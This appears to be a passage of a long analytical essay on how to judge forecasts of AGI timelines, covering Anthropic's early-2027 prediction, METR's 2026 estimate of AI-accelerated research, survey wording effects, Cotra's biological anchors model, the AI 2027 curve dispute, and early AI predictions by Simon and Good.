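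The digits can still carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to coarser values, such as those matching the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, and it did so most for the best forecasters.

It's easy to calculate how much rounding worsens a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecast of 3% has an expected score of 0.0291, and rounding it to 10% adds 0.07², or 0.0049, which makes the score 17% worse. Rounding 47% to 50% makes it only 0.4% worse. But Friedman and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy from rounding didn't depend on extreme probabilities. Their questions were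 about world politics and mostly resolved within months, so it's harder to say how many digits are worth keeping in a forecast of AGI.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends using exact numbers in AI forecasts in a footnote to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026. Greenblatt expects to do slightly worse if forced to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, but also expects to change the numbers a lot after more thought. These claims are compatible because a forecast of 26% that may become 20% next week can still be a little better than "about 30%" today. Readers therefore have some reason to keep the exact digits when a forecaster has a good record, but exact digits are poor evidence that an unfamiliar forecaster has a good record.

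### Anthropic's date of early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its description of powerful AI included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt tried to make this forecast checkable.

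Greenblatt takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research and development without human help. It could also do the remote scientific work of most companies in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

Anthropic stated the probability even less clearly than the milestone. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in the document it submitted. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and estimated the actual probability at around 6%.

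A reader would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to go from 6% to 50% on Anthropic's word alone. Anthropic's private information might justify some increase, but a ratio of 16 seems far too high for the word of a company that benefits when people believe the forecast and whose wording changed from one document to the next.

Greenblatt based the 6% mainly on the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. The trend implied tasks of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, and powerful AI by March 2027 seemed to require much more. To see how much more, Greenblatt compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. In this version, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It does virtually all research engineering by December and all AI research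 by February 2027.

Greenblatt also said in advance what would count as evidence for Anthropic's view. If AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold in June 2026 and usually completing tasks of several weeks, Greenblatt's probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise to perhaps 15%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, so even eight months of progress on Anthropic's schedule would have been much weaker evidence than a reader needs to accept the date.

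Progress did surprise Greenblatt, whose probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to about 26% by April 2026. One reason was that AI could handle easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as its limit on standard tests, while Greenblatt had expected about four times. The 26% is for a later date and a less demanding milestone than powerful AI by early 2027, so it doesn't replace the 6%, but it came from the same sort of evidence.

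Anthropic's predicted date has moved later. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than everyone might be "only 1–2 years" away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the trend of improvement with computing power continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder, has given about a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*. If powerful AI includes automated AI research, Clark can't consistently give it an even chance of arriving by early 2027.

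A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that the date was a "slightly stale 'company line'" that nobody had officially withdrawn. The later statements fit that guess fairly well. The original prediction can still come true, since its deadline is July 2027, but by mid-2026 it was no longer good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed.

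### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

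METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of test scores, the main public measurement, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

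Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the speed-up. The public therefore has little more than a number to go on for that question.

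But the number, though given without reasons, comes from people who saw the data, so METR is much closer to the newspaper than to the futurist. The terms of the redaction also matter, because METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and could disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. If Anthropic had been able to block conclusions, the public would have seen only the ones Anthropic liked, and the likelihood ratio would be far lower. However, METR cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

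Anthropic's August report shows why an outside estimate was worth having. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

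The estimate spread quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) appeared the same day, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and Bot Mutiny both summarized the findings a day later. All three relied on the same source, so together they provide no more independent evidence for the estimate than any one of them.

### Who should have moved, and how far

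People reacted to METR's estimate very differently, and some of the difference is legitimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz asks those who changed their forecasts a lot what they had expected METR to find. Their expectations matter because, by Bayes' rule, evidence can raise the probability of a claim to at most its earlier probability divided by the probability the reader gave to seeing that evidence. Someone who thought a claim 40% likely and was 80% sure that METR would report a doubling can go to at most 50%, while a reader who gave the doubling a 10% chance could go much higher.

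Lifland and colleagues were badly surprised in November, when they calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the fastest of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027.

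They reached that date by several methods. Extending recent trends in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They also took their old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later when the futures also had to match an estimate for May 2026. The dates agree quite well, but most of the methods depend on data from inside one company, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The February date also comes from a small and unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle why. They seem right to have moved toward earlier dates, but the new dates should have wider margins of error than the old ones.

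Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects most strongly to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Lifland and colleagues gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR measured progress in automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually grant that AI research may speed up, but argue that something else, such as collecting data in other fields, will then slow progress. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is no evidence at all about whether that will happen.

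As an invented example, suppose METR's report leads two people to raise their estimates of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. One thinks that, if this happens, there is an 80% chance that broader superhuman ability follows by the end of the year, so their estimate of the chance of both rises from 16% to 48%. The other thinks there is only a 20% chance that it follows, so their estimate rises from 4% to 12%. Both estimates have tripled, but they still differ by a factor of four.

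Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) suggests a small correction to Tadepalli. Some economists had argued that faster researchers would barely speed up AI progress because they would soon run short of computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in computing power counts against the strong form of that view, though a shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore changed his view a lot on how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an explosive acceleration follows. This evidence concerns computing power, so Tadepalli's point about data from other fields still holds.

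Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which a company would naturally increase if its researchers became more productive. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to the trend would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

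How much faster Anthropic's researchers work is also in doubt. Cotra estimated that they would need to be about ten times as fast. AI progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' speed has to rise by much more than the overall pace. The estimate fits informal polls at Anthropic in which employees reported working about 12 times as fast. Tadepalli replies that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, which implies that they work about 1.3 times as fast.

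The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI asked about going back from the newest AI to an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than giving up AI entirely. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than 1.3. But the range is very wide, and it matters for Anthropic's original date as well. Greenblatt's compressed timeline had research engineers working about 1.3 times as fast in October 2025 and five times as fast by September 2026. Anthropic is ahead of that schedule if the polls there are right, but barely above its October 2025 level if its researchers are more like OpenAI's.

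Mowshowitz thinks the move toward earlier dates was correct, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that so many people moved so far in one direction, and points to Google DeepMind. Its new models had nearly caught up in public tests, even though its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if AI-accelerated research were already determining which company led. This is much weaker evidence than METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, because nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare, but it is a reason to move forecasts back a little toward later dates.

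## How habits, question wording and guessed inputs produce dates

A forecast date is weak evidence if something unrelated to AI could easily have changed it. A survey might have produced a different year if its question had been worded differently, and the result of a calculation that looks rigorous may depend mostly on one guess. To check for these problems, a reader has to look at how the forecaster arrived at the date.

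### Anchors and round numbers

Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) that an irrelevant number can affect an estimate. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participant then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the difference. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, and explained that people start from a number and don't move far enough away from it.

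Forecasters of AI usually start from a relevant number, so it is hard to tell whether they have anchored on it or used it sensibly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. (An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.) The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public all lay between 3 and 4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel may have anchored on 1.5 hours, or the experts may have just extended an old trend that no longer held. METR had reported in 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months over the long run, which would turn 1.5 hours into 3.4 by December 31, and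 the experts' median forecast was also 3.4.

The institute found a much larger effect in 2023, when it asked people for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Their median was 1 in 15 million, so the first group's median was 750,000 times higher. The examples probably acted as anchors, but the format may also have mattered, since few people would think to write 0.000007%.

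Another habit is giving round numbers. Someone who says AGI is "about 20 years away" would probably never have said 19, so adding 20 to 2026 turns a vague answer into an exact-looking 2046. Past forecasters of AI tended to favor dates 15 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters only repeat a comfortable distance, their predicted dates get a year later every year.

Large surveys, by contrast, show that AI researchers as a group weren't repeating the same number of years out of habit. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined answers of 352 researchers gave even odds that machines would beat humans at every task within 45 years, or by 2061. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the answer to the same question in 2022 was 2060, which was then only 38 years away. This doesn't show that 2060 was a good estimate.

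AI researchers seem to have picked up some expectations from the people around them. In the 2016 survey, Asian researchers expected it to take 30 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and North Americans expected it to take 74, though both groups could read the same papers. By 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it only 11 years sooner than the rest.

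There is little evidence for the plausible theory that people date a breakthrough so that they will live to see it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes–Garreau law. The original evidence was an impression of a few enthusiasts. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible when they were about 70. If the law held generally, older forecasters would expect shorter waits because they have fewer years left. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared dated AI predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), and didn't find this pattern.

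Speculation about motives is also a poor reason to reject a forecast, because it can be used against any date. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander recalls that some critics accused forecasters of choosing early dates for AGI so that they could expect to live forever, while others accused them of choosing dates too late for anyone to check.

### How the wording of a survey changes its date

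Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in fall 2023. They asked some when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

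An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility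 and imagined employers actually replacing everyone.

The occupation forecast has also changed by decades between surveys. It was 2138 (122 years away) in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for full automation of occupations moved 26 years later, while the forecast for full automation of tasks moved one year earlier. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both changes. The 2116 date probably deserves very little weight.

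Even with the definition fixed, the forecast depends on whether respondents are asked for probabilities or for years. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the milestone was within each. They gave the other half three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years each would take to reach. For machines that beat humans at every task, the first half's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second half's within 17. Perhaps the 50-year option made long waits seem more normal. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally, and their forecast of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects usually shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

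The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the date. In 2022, the combined forecast put the tasks milestone 37 years away. A year later, even the half of respondents with the later forecast put it 34 years away. Both surveys used the same wording, so researchers clearly came to expect this milestone sooner, whatever the right year is.

Survey dates also depend on choices made in the analysis. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which 289 researchers gave a combined date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, and notes that the date varied somewhat with how their answers were combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and summarizes the experts' view as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. One line of research therefore supports both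 "even odds by 2047" and "unlikely by 2048". AI Impacts recommends quoting the range if there is room for only one sentence. That seems right, because a single median year hides the fact that versions of the same question produced answers decades apart.

Even the people who write a question can misreport the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average expert's answer to its 2025 question about "rapid" AI progress as a 23% chance. The panelists had actually estimated what *percentage of the panel* would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, from a list that also offered "moderate" and "slow". A panelist could answer 23 because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because they see a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute scores the question by squared error, and 23 minimizes the expected error in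 both cases. If it scored absolute errors, a panelist with the second belief should answer 0.

The institute corrected the report after criticism from titotal and another reader, who had spotted the problem first. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose "rapid". The correction can't show what the experts meant, though, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

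They may not have agreed on the options either. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The reader who spotted the error put the chance that AI would have such abilities by 2030 well below 0.1%, while one of the report's authors said that some people thought AI already had them.

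### The biological anchors model

Readers can check the steps of a calculation, which may make it seem safer than a survey. In 2020, Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the most influential calculation of when AGI would arrive. She estimated how much computing power training AGI would take, projected how much would be available each year, and found the year when enough would be available.

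Cotra measured computing power in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken about 10²³ of them. Cotra estimated the number needed for AGI using comparisons with biology, or "anchors". For several anchors, Cotra started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals during evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors.

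The amount of computing power available depends on how much companies spend, how much of it a dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. Halving the number of operations an algorithm needs is as useful as doubling the hardware, so Cotra multiplied the three growth rates to get the growth of *effective* computing power.

The gap to close was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, from 10²³ to 10³⁵. If effective computing power becomes *g* times as large every year, then:

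years to close the gap = 12 / log₁₀ *g*

With Cotra's inputs, *g* is about 3.6, which gives 12/0.556, or about 22 years, and a date of 2042. Cotra's actual median was in the early 2050s, partly because spending in the full model can't grow at the same rate forever. With data for 2020 to 2025 from the research organization Epoch AI, *g* is 10.7, which gives 12/1.029, or about 12 years. Davidson published an updated version in 2023 with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

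A sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs one at a time, shows where the ten years went:

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Yearly growth of effective computing power | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 times | 22 |
| AGI needs ten times as much computing power | 3.6 times | 23 |
| Physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold | 4.7 times | 18 |
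| Algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both growth rates corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Algorithms account for most of the error, and Cotra had warned readers about that input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The estimate came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019, a program needed 44 times less computation to recognize images as well as AlexNet, a famous system from 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra thought that progress on such a narrow, well-defined test would probably overstate progress toward AGI, and lowered the figure to about 30%. The actual figure turned out to be about 200%. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already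 made the obvious savings, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra's adjustment was sensible, but it made the estimate less accurate. Without it, the answer in the table's first row would have been 18 years.

### What the critics got right

The best-known critics mostly attacked other parts of the model. Yudkowsky didn't believe the anchors were any guide to how much computing power AGI needs. He also expected somebody to invent a new way of building AI that would make the calculation obsolete. He argued that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably succeed sooner.

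The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. With enough cheap computing power, some method will eventually work, even one as wasteful as simulating evolution. The most accurate criticism anyone made was nostalgebraist's passing complaint that Cotra had based the forecast for algorithms on one paper about image recognition and had spent time on the wrong things.

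Alexander, who also helped to write *AI 2027*, thinks the anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, the one based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the date. This can happen because, as the table shows, a tenfold error in the required computing power moves the date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate. Alexander also thinks that no new method has replaced the existing ones, so progress has stayed measurable in effective computing power, and that correcting a single input would have made the forecast look brilliant.

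One critic replied to Alexander that silly anchors aren't justified just because they cancel out. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of about two typically gives an estimate wrong by a factor of four or five, which is often good enough, but only if every guess has some connection to reality. Suppose an economist predicts 2.5% growth after averaging in small chances that Christ returns and ends all work and that aliens share their technology. The two might cancel out, but the prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The critic also thought Yudkowsky had been partly right about new methods, because AI progress sped up from 2024, when companies let models reason for longer before answering. Alexander considers that change too small to count.

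Events have tested only half of the model. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms. Those three could be measured, but nobody can yet measure how much computing power AGI needs. Alexander's praise for the corrected model rests on its date of about 2030, which fits what many forecasters now expect. That agreement doesn't show the date is right, especially since many of those forecasters have read Cotra's report. The anchors also matter more than the table suggests if they are very wrong. At 10.7-fold growth a year, an error of six orders of magnitude moves the date by about six years.

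### The dispute over the *AI 2027* timelines model

*AI 2027* supplemented its story with a model, and the argument about that model shows how the choice of curve can matter more than the data. Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods started from METR's measurements and assumed that the 80% time horizon was 15 minutes in 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months. They then calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months of work would be enough, while Lifland required ten years.

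They gave about 40% weight to a curve on which the doubling time stays at 4.5 months (before allowing for help from AI itself), and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In 2025, titotal, who works as a computational physicist, went through the code and attacked the second curve in particular. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. The time for *n* doublings is:

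4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches any time horizon, even a trillion years, in under four years.

As a result, the starting point hardly matters. Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work takes about ten doublings, or 29 months on this curve. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds* would require another 36 doublings, but they would add only 15 months, compared with more than 13 years on the curve with steady doublings. When somebody ran the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026 and the median was 2035.

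The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more. At 10%, the superexponential curve takes 37 months to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years. At 5% it takes 51 months, and at 15% it takes 28. Nobody had measurements for this figure, and the authors gave little reason for choosing 10%. The simulation still kept it fixed, although it varied several other inputs to reflect uncertainty about them. On this curve, the 10% therefore influenced the result much more than METR's measurement of what AI could do.

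Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, promised to correct several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They had argued for the superexponential curve partly because companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but they dropped that argument because titotal had pointed out that it seemed to support slower growth. They accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought some speeding up was plausible. They argued that an AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, while going from one day to ten days may take many. They also said that anyone who agreed with the rest of the model but was sure the trend wouldn't speed up this way should still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland's updated version, which did allow for uncertainty about the 10% cut in each successive doubling time,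 had medians of 2029 and 2030.

Their broader defense was that no forecast of AGI can rely only on data, and that theirs was the "least bad" available. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* partly supports them, arguing that most claims in this debate would fail sooner under such close inspection because the people making them would have to say "I made it up". That is a good reason to respect the forecasters for publishing their code, but it doesn't make the 10% any better founded.

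A commenter put the more important objection to Lifland, that "smart people with a good record feel that this is about right, and found functions that fit the feeling" is a different kind of evidence from "this is where existing trends lead". Lifland mostly agreed, and admitted to probably having tuned the inputs toward existing beliefs to some extent, despite trying not to. But the model had also changed the forecasters' beliefs. Kokotajlo had moved to a median of 2028 largely because of it, and Lifland's dates had shifted too.

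### Drawing the curve by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight questioned what the mathematics contributed to the forecast. The post argues that mathematical models are most useful when people understand the rules well but the rules interact in complicated ways, as in the climate, where a computer can work through interactions that no person could follow. Nobody knows the rules that decide how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105, so a forecaster may do better to note that the number rose by nine in 80 years, guess 18, and adjust from there. The *AI 2027* model had no separate inputs for money, chips and algorithms, and mostly projected one line on a graph.

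So dynomight plotted METR's data, drew 50 plausible continuations by hand, and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year. The results look like any other forecast:

| Length of task that AI must complete | Curves that get there by 2050 | Median date for those curves | All curves that get there by that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 94% | early 2032 | 47% |
| 1 year | 88% | late 2034 | 44% |
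| 10 years | 54% | late 2037 | 27% |

The last column is derived from the others and isn't in dynomight's table. The median dates must leave out the curves that never arrive, because dynomight gives 2045 as the date by which 90% have reached ten-year tasks, although only 54% of all the curves do so by 2050. A reader who saw an even chance of arrival by late 2037 would be nearly twice as confident as the curves justify.

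Hand-drawn curves are as subjective as the 10%, and 50 curves from one person are still one person's opinion. Their advantage is that everybody can see they are subjective. The method also keeps attention on whether the line will keep rising, and dynomight points out that a flaw in the *AI 2027* equations is no reason to expect it to stop.

Fitting a curve by computer doesn't guarantee a better curve. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and projected where the trend would probably go. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the danger of this soon became clear when the next model came out. Exponential growth must level off eventually, but that is no reason to expect it to do so just when someone analyzes it.

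### How much data there is to fit

All of these curves depend on a small amount of public data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from that data but ended up auditing it instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, including those Costa needed for the forecast, but it isn't a complete list.

To predict AI's abilities from computing power, a forecaster needs systems for which both are known. Costa found an estimate of training computation for 43 of the 62 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 systems that anyone can download have a computation estimate, and none has a time horizon. Of the 27 that can't be downloaded, 19 have no computation estimate, including every 2026 release in the sample. A forecaster can draw a line through the seven points, but can't tell from it whether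 computing power, better algorithms or something else made the later systems more capable.

Many forecasts use only time horizons, which avoids this problem but makes them dependent on METR. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon project. By a standard index of concentration, the whole collection is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks suit AI better than ordinary work does, all 52 measurements share that error, and a narrow margin of error around the fitted curve doesn't include it.

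Changing the test can also change the measured rate of progress. METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, and Costa compared the old and new results for seven systems measured on both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If that held generally, a time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old scale would double every 5.8 months on the new one, only because the tasks changed. The estimate is rough because it rests on seven systems, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost none to nearly twice the estimate. But a forecaster who joins old results to new ones without checking could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

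Costa concludes that people can still forecast AI, but that anyone who publishes a date should say exactly what it refers to, which version of which test it relies on, how the AI was set up, which sources are independent, and how others can check the method against later results. Companies have much more data about their own systems, so their private forecasts may be better supported, but outsiders can't tell.

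### When a calculation counts as evidence

A calculation is evidence for a date if different measurements would have produced a different date. Cotra's projection of spending on AI largely meets this test. A date that depends mostly on the 10% in the superexponential curve doesn't, because it is the forecasters' opinion expressed as a calculation. That opinion may still be a good one, and a reader can weigh it like any other expert's date, but treating the model as independent support for it would count the same opinion twice.

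It also matters whether the authors would have accepted an unwelcome answer. If they adjust the inputs until the date looks right to them, a reader who already knows their opinion learns nothing from the model. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 is a good sign because his own model changed his mind. Readers can seldom see whether authors adjusted the inputs to fit their opinion, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test influential AI models and publish sensitivity analyses of them.

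Such an analysis shows which guess readers need to agree with. They can ignore the guess about nematodes, because the date hardly depends on it, and concentrate on how fast algorithms improve. But the analysis is only as good as the range the modeler tries for each input. If Cotra had varied the yearly improvement in algorithms between 1.2-fold and 1.7-fold, a range that includes the rate from the image-recognition study, the 22 years would have become anything from 18 to 23. The model would have looked fairly robust even though the range excluded the true rate of about 3-fold.

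Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools for changing them, yet the model still put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, said in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for core inputs such as algorithmic progress. Changing inputs one at a time would not have fully solved this, because several of Cotra's errors shifted the forecast in the same direction and their effects added up. Changing inputs also cannot show the effect of factors the model leaves out. Cotra's model had no input for the length of training runs, which companies later increased.

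Sometimes the most useful thing a sensitivity analysis can show is that no single estimate is usable. In 2015, an analyst had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fiber composites in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The analyst reported that spread instead of a single number, along with a chart of the ways the market might develop and how to respond to each.

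## How often past dated forecasts came true

Readers who can't check how a forecaster arrived at a date can still look at how often such dates have been right. Forecasts of things other than human-level AI have come true nearly half the time. For human-level AI, people usually say "never" and quote a few famous predictions from the 1950s and 1960s, but some of those quotations are weaker evidence than they seem.

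### The famous early predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, dates this to 1965. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was describing human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers in person. But Simon expected this for economic reasons. He still thought that machines would be able to do those jobs by about 1980, and they weren't able to.

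In 1957, Simon also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion forty years later, in 1997.

The mathematician I. J. Good changed his date several times. In 1959, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone managed to build one within a century, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962, he guessed 1978. In 1965, he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970, his date was 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 statement is a mild error, because someone who gives events a 55% chance should be wrong about 45% of them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions nevertheless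 lists it alongside Simon's flat assertion.

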